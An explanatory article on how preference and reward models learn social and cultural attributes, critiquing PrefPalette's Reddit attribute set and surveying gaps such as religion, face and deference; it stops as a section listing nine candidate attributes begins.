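# Social and cultural attributes in learned preference models: which are covered, and what happens when data on them are sparse

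## Preference models, attributes and groups

A preference model is a machine-learning model trained to give the higher score to whichever of two texts people prefer. Some researchers build these models to study human judgment, for example by predicting which comments an online community will upvote. Most interest in them comes from work on chatbots, where developers use the scores to train language models. A preference model used this way is called a reward model.

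People judge texts partly on social and cultural grounds. For example, readers disagree about whether an answer should be polite or blunt and whether it should appeal to religion. A preference model learns these preferences from recorded choices, so what it learns depends on which texts people compared and who those people were.

### Learning from pairs

Each training example for a preference model contains a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer somebody chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which developers add a small layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the model's final internal state into a single number, the score.

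To connect scores with choices, most preference models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that every text has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge picking text A over text B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a text is e raised to its score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

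The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.5 gives 92%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

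loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model assigns a probability of 73% to the answer the person chose, the loss is 0.31. If it assigns only 27%, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other answer's.

Developers have the language model write many answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Whatever raises the score tends to become more common in the language model's writing, whether or not anyone intended it.

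The formula is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that two of its assumptions fail in practice: that only the difference in scores matters, and that preferences are transitive (if people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C). Lambert thinks the formula is still a useful approximation that often works well.

A third assumption, about people, is probably the bigger problem for social and cultural attributes. Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one score per text. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that this amounts to inventing a single user whose preferences match the population average. Suppose 51% of people prefer one of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves the same 49% unhappy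 every time, while alternating in proportion to the votes leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

### Attributes, weights and groups

An attribute is a property of a text that can affect how people judge it. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) gives formality, humour and the expression of cultural values as examples. A weight is how much, and in which direction, an attribute moves the preference of a particular person or group. A group is a set of people who share a characteristic. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) forms groups by selecting survey respondents with a given demographic trait or combination of traits.

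Groups, attributes and weights are easiest to confuse with religion. Being Muslim is a fact about a reader, quoting the Quran is a fact about a text, and how much a particular Muslim reader likes answers that quote the Quran is a weight. That weight could be large, zero or negative, and it can be determined only from that reader's choices.

The simplest way to put these pieces together is an additive model. For a person h and K attributes, the score of a text is

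r_h(text) = w_h1 × a_1(text) + w_h2 × a_2(text) + … + w_hK × a_K(text),

where a_k(text) is the level of attribute k in the text and w_hk is the weight that person h puts on it. Barreto and colleagues use this form, and so does *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). The attribute levels are the same for everyone. Only the weights differ between people.

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement and gets two answers. Text A relies heavily on faith and offers a little practical advice, while text B leaves faith out and offers more advice. Ana and Ben each choose one.

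| | Appeal to faith | Practical advice | Ana's score | Ben's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text A (levels) | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Text B (levels) | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ana's weights | 1.0 | 0.5 | | |
| Ben's weights | −0.5 | 1.0 | | |

Ana's score for A is 3 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, and her score for B is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. This 2.5-point lead gives her a 92% probability of picking A. Ben's scores differ by the same amount in the other direction, so his probability of picking A is 8%. If we pool many choices from both of them in equal numbers, text A wins half the time, and the best single preference model gives the two texts equal scores. That model fits the pooled data perfectly but is wrong about both Ana and Ben, because it gives each of them a 50% probability of picking A.

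Some versions of the additive model don't allow negative weights like Ben's. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which gives conciseness and formality as example attributes, requires weights to be zero or more and add up to one. Under that rule, the model can represent people who care about appeals to faith to different degrees, but it needs a second attribute that runs the opposite way to represent anyone who dislikes them. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this restriction on artificial data in which some simulated people liked what others disliked. With a single learned dimension, an earlier method with non-negative weights predicted 51% of choices correctly, about chance, while their own method, which allows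 negative weights, predicted 89%. With two dimensions, the earlier method did about as well as theirs.

A fixed weight also ignores context. Li and colleagues note that people value humour highly in stand-up comedy and less in news reporting, so a single humour weight per person will be wrong in some contexts.

A group can also have weights, usually those that best fit its members' pooled choices. This raises the problem of Ana and Ben on a larger scale. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose between chatbot answers curated to differ in values, such as secular and traditional ones. In all five countries, preferences centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people were clearly to either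 side, so a national average weight would describe many of them badly.

### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence on how preferences differ between groups comes from PRISM, a dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific in late 2023. Each participant first completed a survey covering age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, command of English, and countries of birth and residence. They also described their values in their own words and rated how much traits such as factuality and creativity matter in a chatbot. Of these participants, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something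 tied to their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn. Analysts can turn the ratings into pairs by counting the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. Because each rating links to a survey profile, they can also sort the pairs by group. Elle counts 60 demographic groups in the data. Some are tiny, such as the 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus, compared with 762 non-religious people and 487 Christians. About 65% of participants are White, 42% come from the United States or the United Kingdom, and 99% of the text is in English.

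### Named and implicit attributes

Researchers can name an attribute in advance by listing it and deciding how to score texts on it before they look at people's choices. An attribute is implicit if it affects those choices but nobody labelled it. A standard reward model relies only on implicit attributes because it maps a text directly to one number. It may well have learned to take politeness into account, for example, but no part of it is labelled as politeness.

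Additive models do not automatically solve this. Barreto and colleagues learn the attributes from the choices themselves, so people need not be able to explain their own taste. But the learned dimensions have no names and are not unique. Eldagla and colleagues show that the dimensions can be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing any score, as long as everyone's weights are adjusted to compensate. An individual dimension therefore has no meaning by itself in such a model, although the total score for a person does.

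Naming attributes has the opposite weakness, because the list may miss what people respond to. Kirk and colleagues read a sample of PRISM answers, guessed what drove the ratings, and tested those guesses on all the answers. Longer answers, answers with numbered points and answers that ended on a question scored higher, while refusals scored lower. Together, these features explained 6% of the variation in ratings. The other 94% leaves room for many implicit attributes, though some of it arises because people use the rating slider differently from one another and from one day to the next.

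Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, argue that fixing the list of attributes beforehand limits what anyone can discover, so they extract attributes from the pairs automatically. In PRISM, they found that answers declining to express personal opinions on controversial topics won about 14 percentage points less often, at equal length. Answers that gave substantive information about abortion when asked won 11 points more often. A preset list of attributes like politeness and humour would not have included either of these.

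### Measurable and expressed preferences

Even a well-chosen list of attributes is of no use if the data contain no information about them. Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences in a dataset. A preference is measurable if the attribute varies between the two answers in a pair, so that people's choices could reveal it. It is expressed if the attribute helps to predict which answer people picked.

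Their example is secular versus traditional values. If the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional, no choice in the dataset can show a preference for one over the other, even though people may care a great deal about the difference.

In the additive model, the difference between person h's scores for texts A and B is the sum, over all attributes k, of w_hk × (a_k(A) − a_k(B)). If the two texts have the same level of an attribute, its term is zero whatever its weight. Suppose Ana now has to choose between two answers that both leave faith out, one with a practical-advice level of 2 and the other with a level of 1. She picks the first with a probability of 62%. Her weight on appeals to faith was 1.0, but the probability would still be 62% if that weight were 10 or −10. Her choices on a million such pairs would show precisely how much she values practical advice, but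 would reveal nothing about her weight on appeals to faith. Only a differing pair, in which one text has more of the attribute than the other, provides information about that attribute's weight.

This happens with real data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the message "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would want an answer that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the language model hardly ever writes the first kind, nobody can choose it. They had language models write sets of four answers to everyday prompts, using the ordinary random sampling that most preference datasets use. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one answer that leaned traditional. They found that PRISM's answers were also too alike in this respect, even though its participants were carefully recruited.

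A preference can also be measurable without being expressed. People may not care about the attribute, or they may have opposite preferences, as Ana and Ben do, that cancel out when their choices are pooled. An expressed preference is a correlation. Movva and colleagues hold answer length constant, but they caution that an attribute that predicts choices may not have caused them.

Splitting the data by person should separate Ana from Ben, but it is less clear whether it does in practice. Eldagla and colleagues divided each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal part. On PRISM, where they had a median of 15 pairs per person to test on, a person's own fitted weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another participant chosen at random. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in PRISM's answers, the share of choices predicted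 correctly rose from 54% to 83%, so the amount of data was enough to detect some preferences, though they could have missed weaker or more complicated ones.

Eldagla and colleagues also found no benefit on Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected with much more data per person and with answers generated to differ in values. Movva and colleagues, however, report that weights fitted to individual annotators improved prediction on the same dataset. They fitted weights only for selected subjective attributes with readable descriptions, whereas Eldagla and colleagues used unnamed learned dimensions and a subsample of 200 English-language users. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

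## A fixed set at work: nineteen norms and values on Reddit

PrefPalette is a preference model that Li and colleagues built for Reddit, using 19 attributes they named in advance. Reddit is a discussion site divided into thousands of communities called subreddits, whose members vote each other's comments up or down. The model treats each subreddit as a group and predicts which of two comments got more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes).

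Li and colleagues prefer votes to the usual paid annotations because people who know a researcher is watching may give the respectable answer, such as saying they would rather relax with a nature documentary than a reality show. Redditors vote whether or not anyone is studying them, so they have less reason to do this. But votes are distorted too, mostly by timing.

### The two lists

Nine of the attributes are what Li and colleagues call sociolinguistic norms, meaning style and manner: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. Six of these come from *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 13 subreddits that shares three authors with PrefPalette. Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 to sort the top 5,000 subreddits into 30 topics and looked for the prominent norms in each. After consulting people who knew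 the subreddits, they kept politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. Most of PrefPalette's list therefore began as a language model's output, which experts then narrowed. Park and colleagues said they had left out optimism, empathy and confidence. PrefPalette includes empathy and adds directness and assertiveness.

The other ten attributes are the basic values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz (2022) describes values as broad goals that guide choices across many situations, and thinks these ten are likely to be universal. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, while power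 and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism.

Schwartz's values, such as tradition, are goals that people have, but PrefPalette uses them as attributes of comments, measuring how strongly a comment expresses each one. Someone who cares about tradition won't necessarily upvote comments that express it, so even a complete list of human values (and there are doubts about whether this one is complete) could miss much of what influences votes.

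### Teaching an attribute by rewriting

PrefPalette must be able to recognise sarcasm before it can learn how much a community likes it. Real comments are poor training data for this because their attributes occur together. If sarcastic comments also tend to be short and rude, a model trained on them may learn to detect shortness or rudeness instead. Li and colleagues therefore made their own examples.

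For each attribute, they sampled 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits and had Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, rewrite every comment at five levels of that attribute. If y is the original and y′ is the rewrite at level l of attribute k, the rewrite should keep the meaning of y and satisfy

a_k(y′) ≈ l, and a_j(y′) ≈ a_j(y) for every other attribute j.

This produced 340,000 rewrites per attribute. The five versions of each comment make ten pairs, or 680,000 pairs per attribute. In each pair, the version that Llama wrote for the higher level counts as having more of the attribute, so nobody had to label the pairs.

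The researchers then trained 19 small predictors, one per attribute, each starting from a Llama model with a billion parameters. They used the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with "has more of the attribute" in place of "preferred".

The researchers designed every training pair so that its two texts differ in their level of the attribute, even for attributes that rarely appear in ordinary comments. On rewrites held out from training, the predictors identified the text with the higher level between 98.4% and 100% of the time, depending on the attribute.

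The method assumes that a rewrite changes only one attribute, but in practice rewrites change more. Li and colleagues print the five versions of one comment for supportiveness. The least supportive version has 57 words, the neutral one 18 and the most supportive 49. The neutral version also drops the slang. A predictor could correctly pick the most supportive version over the neutral one just by choosing the longer or more informal text. The Schwartz values may be even harder to change one at a time. If Schwartz is right that nobody can pursue two conflicting values in a single act, raising a comment's level of tradition without changing its self-direction may be close to impossible.

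Other researchers who rewrite texts face the same problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models directly on rewrites of this kind, but it treats perfect rewrites as intractable and uses approximations. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to correct for the biases of language models acting as judges, derives a less strict condition that allows some errors to go undetected by the checks, as long as they are small compared with the intended change.

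How much the side effects of rewriting distort an estimate depends on which texts one compares. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the initial vowel affected a reward model's scores. The true effect should be about zero. But GPT-4o fixed typos whenever it rewrote a review, so comparing originals with rewrites made an initial vowel appear to lower the score. When the researchers instead compared each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, both texts had clean spelling and the estimated effect was close to zero.

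PrefPalette already has some of this protection because both texts in each training pair are rewrites, so the effects of typo correction should mostly cancel out. But side effects cancel out only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the word counts in the supportiveness example suggest that some do.

In ValueScope, Park and colleagues used rewriting to estimate how a community would react to more or less of a norm. They trained a separate vote predictor for each subreddit, had a Llama model rewrite real comments at five levels of the norm, and compared the predicted votes for each rewrite with those for the original. They then plotted the differences as a curve of approval against the level of the norm. In politics subreddits, predicted approval barely differed between formal and neutral comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. r/askscience showed a stronger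 preference for supportive comments than its parody, r/shittyaskscience.

Because these curves compare originals with rewrites, any general dislike of machine-written text could distort them. Park and colleagues filtered out rewrites that weren't fluent or didn't preserve the original content, which removed 33%, and then asked people familiar with the communities to check a sample. These annotators judged 86% of the remaining pairs at least roughly similar in content, and thought 71% of the rewrites were good enough to post in the subreddit, compared with 91% of the originals. The filtered rewrites therefore still differed from real comments in ways that members could notice. Li and colleagues report no comparable filter for PrefPalette.

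### From nineteen predictors to one score

The main part of PrefPalette is another billion-parameter Llama model, which reads a post and a comment. Its final internal state, a long list of numbers, is h_text. Each of the 19 predictors also produces an internal state, h_k. PrefPalette combines them as

score = w · (h_text + γ × (α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + … + α_19 h_19)) + b,

where w and b are learned and turn the combined state into a single number, and γ is a learned number, initially 0.5, that sets how much the attributes contribute overall. The α's are attention weights. A small network computes a relevance number e_k for each attribute from h_k and h_text, and a softmax turns these into shares:

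α_k = exp(e_k) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_19)).

The shares are positive and add up to one. They differ from comment to comment, so humour can get a much larger share in one context than in another, which fixed weights do not allow. To describe a community, Li and colleagues average the shares over its comments.

Running 19 extra models for every comment takes a lot of computation, so the researchers phase the attributes out. During training they randomly leave out the whole attribute term, with a probability that rises from zero to 80% over the first 60% of training and then stays there. The main model therefore has to learn to predict votes from the text alone, ideally after picking up something from the predictors. At deployment developers can drop the predictors, leaving score = w · h_text + b, an ordinary reward model in which every attribute is implicit again and there are no attention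 weights to inspect.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Li and colleagues trained on posts and comments from 2022 and tested on 45 of the 680 communities, chosen at random. They give the number of comment pairs per community as up to 100,000 in one part of the paper and 10,000 in another. The table shows the average share of pairs that each model predicted correctly, along with results from a second test on comments from January 2023.

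| Model | What it uses | 2022 test | January 2023 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Instructions only, no training on votes | 57.9% | not reported |
| Dialog-RPT | Training on votes, with post and comment text | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| ValueScope's vote predictor | The same plus time data | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette-Score | The same plus 19 attribute scores, added to the text | 84.0% | 68.0% |
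| PrefPalette | The predictors' internal states, combined by attention, in place of the scores | 84.9% | 69.3% |

The headline result is that PrefPalette outperforms GPT-4o by 46.6%. This is a relative gain, from 57.9% to 84.9%, or 27.0 percentage points. The 19 attributes account for only 1.2 of those points. Dialog-RPT, a preference model with no named attributes, already outperforms GPT-4o by 23.0 points, and adding time data accounts for another 2.8.

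GPT-4o is a weak baseline here because it is a 2024 model that was not trained on these votes, and untrained models do badly at this sort of task. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models a profile of a subreddit and about four comments, and asked which comment the community preferred. GPT-4o was right 38.6% of the time and the best model 40.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for smaller communities.

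A model trained on a community's choices also learns which community's preferences to predict. In *ComPO*, the source of PrefPalette's method for prompting GPT-4o, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2025) found that including the subreddit's name during preference training substantially improved a language model, while random subreddit names made it much worse. The name provides useful information about a community's preferences even without a list of attributes.

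Models trained on votes learn more than taste, partly because an early comment has more time to collect votes than a late one. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on short stories from the subreddit r/WritingPrompts. In every test pair the more popular story was also the later one, and the test set was balanced for length. A small model trained on pairs that ignored posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy. Taking posting time into account raised this to 70%, but that model mostly chose the longer story. A larger model trained on carefully selected pairs reached 78%, against 73% for the best untrained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model's lead was thus 5 points, compared with 23 on PrefPalette's test. The texts and models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but part of the 23 points may well reflect voting habits that have little to do with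 what people like.

The January 2023 test gives another reason for some caution. PrefPalette's accuracy fell by 15.6 points on comments from that month, the first after its training data ended, although Li and colleagues describe its robustness over time as strong. ValueScope's vote predictor fell by 15.7 points, so PrefPalette kept its small lead, but the attributes did almost nothing to reduce the drop.

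### What the nineteen attributes add

To see which attributes help, Li and colleagues also trained versions of PrefPalette with only the norms, only the values, or no attributes. They report results for six communities and the overall average. The table shows the accuracy without attributes and how many percentage points each set adds.

| Community | Accuracy without attributes | Gain from 9 norms | Gain from 10 values | Gain from all 19 |
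| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/humor | 87.3% | +4.5 | +1.3 | +4.1 |
| r/destiny2 | 71.2% | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| r/TooAfraidToAsk | 70.8% | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| r/unpopularopinion | 69.0% | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| r/Conservative | 74.5% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| r/KitchenConfidential | 77.4% | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Average | 83.7% | +0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

On average, the norms raise accuracy to 84.5%, the values to 84.4% and the two together to 84.9%, so neither list is clearly more useful. The lists overlap a little, because the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The largest gain in the table is in r/humor, where the norms (which include humour) add 4.5 points.

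Adding attributes does not reliably help a given community, even when it helps on average. In r/humor, adding the ten values to the nine norms lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. In r/destiny2, a subreddit for a video game, the full set did worse than either list alone. These drops are small, and the table has no error margins. In the main results, the margins over three training runs reach 0.66 points for a single community, so chance could explain all of the drops. Still, r/TooAfraidToAsk is the only one of the six communities where the full set beat both shorter lists.

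Adding an attribute could also plausibly hurt. The attention weights add up to one, so a new attribute takes some weight from the others. If it has little to do with what a community likes, the model has to learn from the votes to ignore it.

The average gain of 1.2 points measures only what the attribute predictors add to a model that already gets the whole comment and can pick up politeness or sarcasm implicitly, so it doesn't show how important the 19 attributes are to Reddit's voters. Measuring the coverage of the list would require a model given only the 19 attribute levels, which Li and colleagues don't report.

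Spangher, Huang and colleagues made roughly this comparison with other criteria in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). They used several algorithms to find criteria that predict people's judgments, scored texts on them, and compared predictions from these scores with those of a model that also reads the text. For votes on r/Jokes, the criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable signal. They did much worse on r/WritingPrompts, where the researchers measured the chance of ranking a random popular story above a random unpopular one, so guessing would score 0.5. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that adding more would never raise it above 0.668. The model that also read the text scored 0.79, or about 0.73 after the researchers allowed for irrelevant cues. Since these criteria came from the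 data, a list fixed beforehand would probably cover less.

It's also unclear how much of PrefPalette's gain comes from the named attributes themselves. PrefPalette-Score, which adds the 19 scores to the text, beats ValueScope's vote predictor by only 0.3 points. Replacing the scores with the attribute predictors' internal states adds the other 0.9 points. Each internal state contains thousands of numbers, so the politeness predictor's state may hold much information about a comment besides its politeness.

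A control experiment could separate these explanations. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the effect of changing an attribute in a text means little until one compares it with the effect of harmless rewording. By the same logic, one could train 19 predictors on irrelevant properties, such as whether a comment starts with a vowel, and use them in PrefPalette. If accuracy still rose by about a point, little of the original gain could be attributed to the named norms and values. Li and colleagues don't include such a control.

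### Reading the attention weights

Li and colleagues present interpretability as PrefPalette's other main advantage. They read the average attention weights as a profile of what each community values, and many of the profiles are plausible. Verbosity ranks high in r/AskHistorians, where the norms favour long, well-researched answers. Sarcasm ranks high in r/MaliciousCompliance, and supportiveness ranks high in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum. Others are harder to explain. Tradition is among the top two attributes in r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak memes, as is empathy in r/dataisbeautiful.

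Unlike a weight in the additive model, an attention weight has no direction. Multiplying out the score formula shows that attribute k contributes γ × α_k × (w · h_k). The attention weight α_k is always positive, and whether the attribute raises or lowers the score depends on w · h_k, which the profiles leave out. A community that loves sarcasm and one that hates it could both have a large attention weight on sarcasm. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) treats direction as a basic requirement for a faithful explanation and notes that most tests of attention ignore it. ValueScope's curves have other problems, but they do show direction.

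The softmax also limits what the weights can show. If there were only three attributes, relevance numbers of 2, 1 and 0 would give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so would −98, −99 and −100. So the weights can rank the listed attributes against each other, but they cannot show that none of them mattered, or that people voted for something that isn't on the list. Any influence from outside the list goes into h_text, which has no labels. Li and colleagues accept that preferences also depend on factors beyond the 19, such as technical accuracy and factual correctness. One would expect both to matter a lot in r/AskHistorians, but its profile, which has verbosity and stimulation at the top, includes neither.

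There is an older dispute about whether attention weights explain anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) shuffled the attention weights in language-processing models and found that the output often barely changed. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a reply that found substitute weights perform less reliably than learned ones. The survey concludes that people should be extremely careful about reading meaning into attention. Those studies mostly concerned attention to the parts of an input, and simple models did better on the shuffling test. PrefPalette's attention is fairly simple, but all 19 predictors read the same comment, so their internal states probably overlap a lot. Shuffling the 19 weights and measuring the loss of accuracy would be an easy test, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

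The worked examples from Li and colleagues do little to support their case. They show six pairs of comments, two from each of three subreddits, and list the three most influential attributes for each pair. Both pairs from a subreddit have the same attributes with the same scores, so these seem to describe the subreddit rather than the individual prediction. For r/confession, the three attributes are stimulation, directness and hedonism, but Li and colleagues credit the correct prediction there to empathy and supportiveness.

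The predictors' accuracy of 98% or more is not much reassurance either, because Llama wrote the test texts in the same way as the training texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the learned attributes directly against human ratings. Park and colleagues did compare ValueScope's norm classifiers with human judgments, and got average F1 scores (which penalise both false alarms and missed cases) of 74 to 83 out of 100 across the four topics they studied. Their models and training labels were different, but a predictor that is nearly perfect on rewrites could easily do this much worse on real comments.

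Li and colleagues checked whether the attributes with the highest attention weights go along with votes. In r/AskHistorians, four annotators compared 100 pairs of comments for each of three attributes: stimulation, which has a high weight there, and security and power, which have low ones. For verbosity, the researchers counted characters instead, both there and in r/HighQualityGifs, where verbosity has a low weight.

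| Attribute | Community | Attention weight | Correlation with votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | High | 0.12 |
| Stimulation | r/AskHistorians | High | 0.10 |
| Security | r/AskHistorians | Low | −0.04 |
| Power | r/AskHistorians | Low | −0.06 |
| Verbosity | r/HighQualityGifs | Low | −0.06 |

The correlations fall in the order the attention weights predict, but they are tiny. A correlation of 0.12 corresponds to about 1.4% of the variation in votes. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a correlation is roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the three results based on human ratings are all compatible with zero and with each other. Li and colleagues attribute the small correlations to the many factors that shape preferences. That's probably true, but if so, even the attributes at the top of the profile account for very little of the voting in that community.

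Li and colleagues warn against treating the learned attributes as objective truths, and they call their list "by no means exhaustive". They leave open whether the approach would work as well for attributes outside the list, especially ones that are "low-resourced or yield sparse preference signals". Rewriting can supply any number of examples of a rare attribute, which may be enough to train a predictor to recognise it. But PrefPalette can learn how much a community likes or dislikes that attribute only from votes on real comments that differ in it.

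## Social and cultural attributes outside the usual sets

PrefPalette includes an unusually large number of social attributes. Most other attribute sets came from attempts to rate the quality of chatbot answers, and they contain very little about manners, values or culture.

### What the usual sets name

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), human raters scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers had found that an earlier dataset led to some inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or overlong answers, so their list mostly reflects those faults. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the same five attributes. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to score answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

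*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines ratings from several datasets in a reward model called ArmoRM. The model predicts 19 ratings for each answer and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. Five of the ratings come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset of computer code. Three others measure overall quality, and one measures safety. ArmoRM's list is as long as PrefPalette's, but its closest rating to a social attribute is safety.

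HelpSteer2's method of collecting ratings would also tend to hide cultural disagreement. Its roughly 1,000 raters were all based in the United States, and the researchers removed prompts that weren't in English. For each answer they kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, and their contractor threw out the work of raters who consistently disagreed with the others. Discarding outlying ratings is reasonable for judging whether an answer is correct, but a rater who thinks it unhelpful to tell people to overrule their parents could easily look careless.

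The table lists nine social and cultural matters that none of these sets names, PrefPalette's included, along with the listed attributes that come closest.

| Matter | Nearest listed attribute | What that attribute misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious framing | Tradition | Many traditions are secular |
| Deference to elders or rank | Conformity, politeness | People can overrule a parent politely |
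| Saving face | Supportiveness, politeness | Whether someone's reputation is at stake |
| Indirect refusal | Directness | Whether a "no" is meant |
| Honour | Power | The duty to answer an insult |
| Collective or individual advice | Benevolence, self-direction | Whose interests should decide |
| Gender roles | Tradition | Which tasks go to men or women |
| Dialect | Formality | Informal text can be in any dialect |
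| Local knowledge | Correctness | Facts that raters elsewhere can't judge |

Some of these gaps are only partial. Schwartz counts devoutness as part of tradition, and honouring parents and elders as part of conformity, so PrefPalette's predictors for those two values probably pick up some religion and some deference. But a single tradition score can't represent someone who likes religious answers and dislikes answers that call cooking women's work.

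### Value frameworks and their critics

Social scientists have made longer lists for other purposes. Schwartz and colleagues later divided his ten values into nineteen (PrefPalette also has nineteen attributes, by coincidence). The refined list separates obeying rules from not upsetting other people. It also adds humility and face (protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation).

Some other frameworks compare whole societies. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. The psychologist Geert Hofstede used six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal). Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist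 Jonathan Haidt, began with five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In their politeness theory, the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argue that people in conversation want others to approve of them (positive face) and not to impose on them (negative face), and that speakers use indirectness and other kinds of tact to protect both.

Hofstede's data came from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, and critics such as the management scholar Brendan McSweeney doubt that the staff of one company can represent a nation. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions explain 70–75% of the variation between countries, but that figure leaves out the variation within them.

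Translation also causes problems, because answers to a survey question about authority aren't comparable if the question means something different in two languages. The original moral foundations questionnaire worked poorly in many non-Western samples, and proponents of moral foundations theory have since split its fairness foundation into equality and proportionality. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that politeness theory's concept of face assumes individuals guarding their own territory, while Japanese speakers pay more attention to their place in relation to others. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the World Values Survey, on which they based their test, omits many culturally specific values, such as Indigenous world views.

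These frameworks are a good source of candidate attributes, but including an attribute in a framework doesn't show that it affects anyone's choice between two texts. Asking people what they want also has problems. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, used a list based on Schwartz's values to code the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal chatbot. They found requests for truthfulness in 49% of the instructions and for politeness in 22%, but only five people asked for devoutness, two for collectivism and one for honouring elders.

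I doubt the data can show that hardly anyone cares about these things. The answers averaged 40 words, and a question about the chatbot's own character may not make people think of the advice it gives about parents. PRISM also has few participants from most religious minorities. One participant did ask for answers that fit their religious views.

### Nine candidates

The two sample answers in each pair below are about the same length and differ, as nearly as possible, in one attribute. The evidence that these attributes matter is uneven. For religious framing and saving face, it includes people's recorded choices. For several others, it comes from reward model scores, which reflect human choices only indirectly. For the rest, it comes from research on how people behave.

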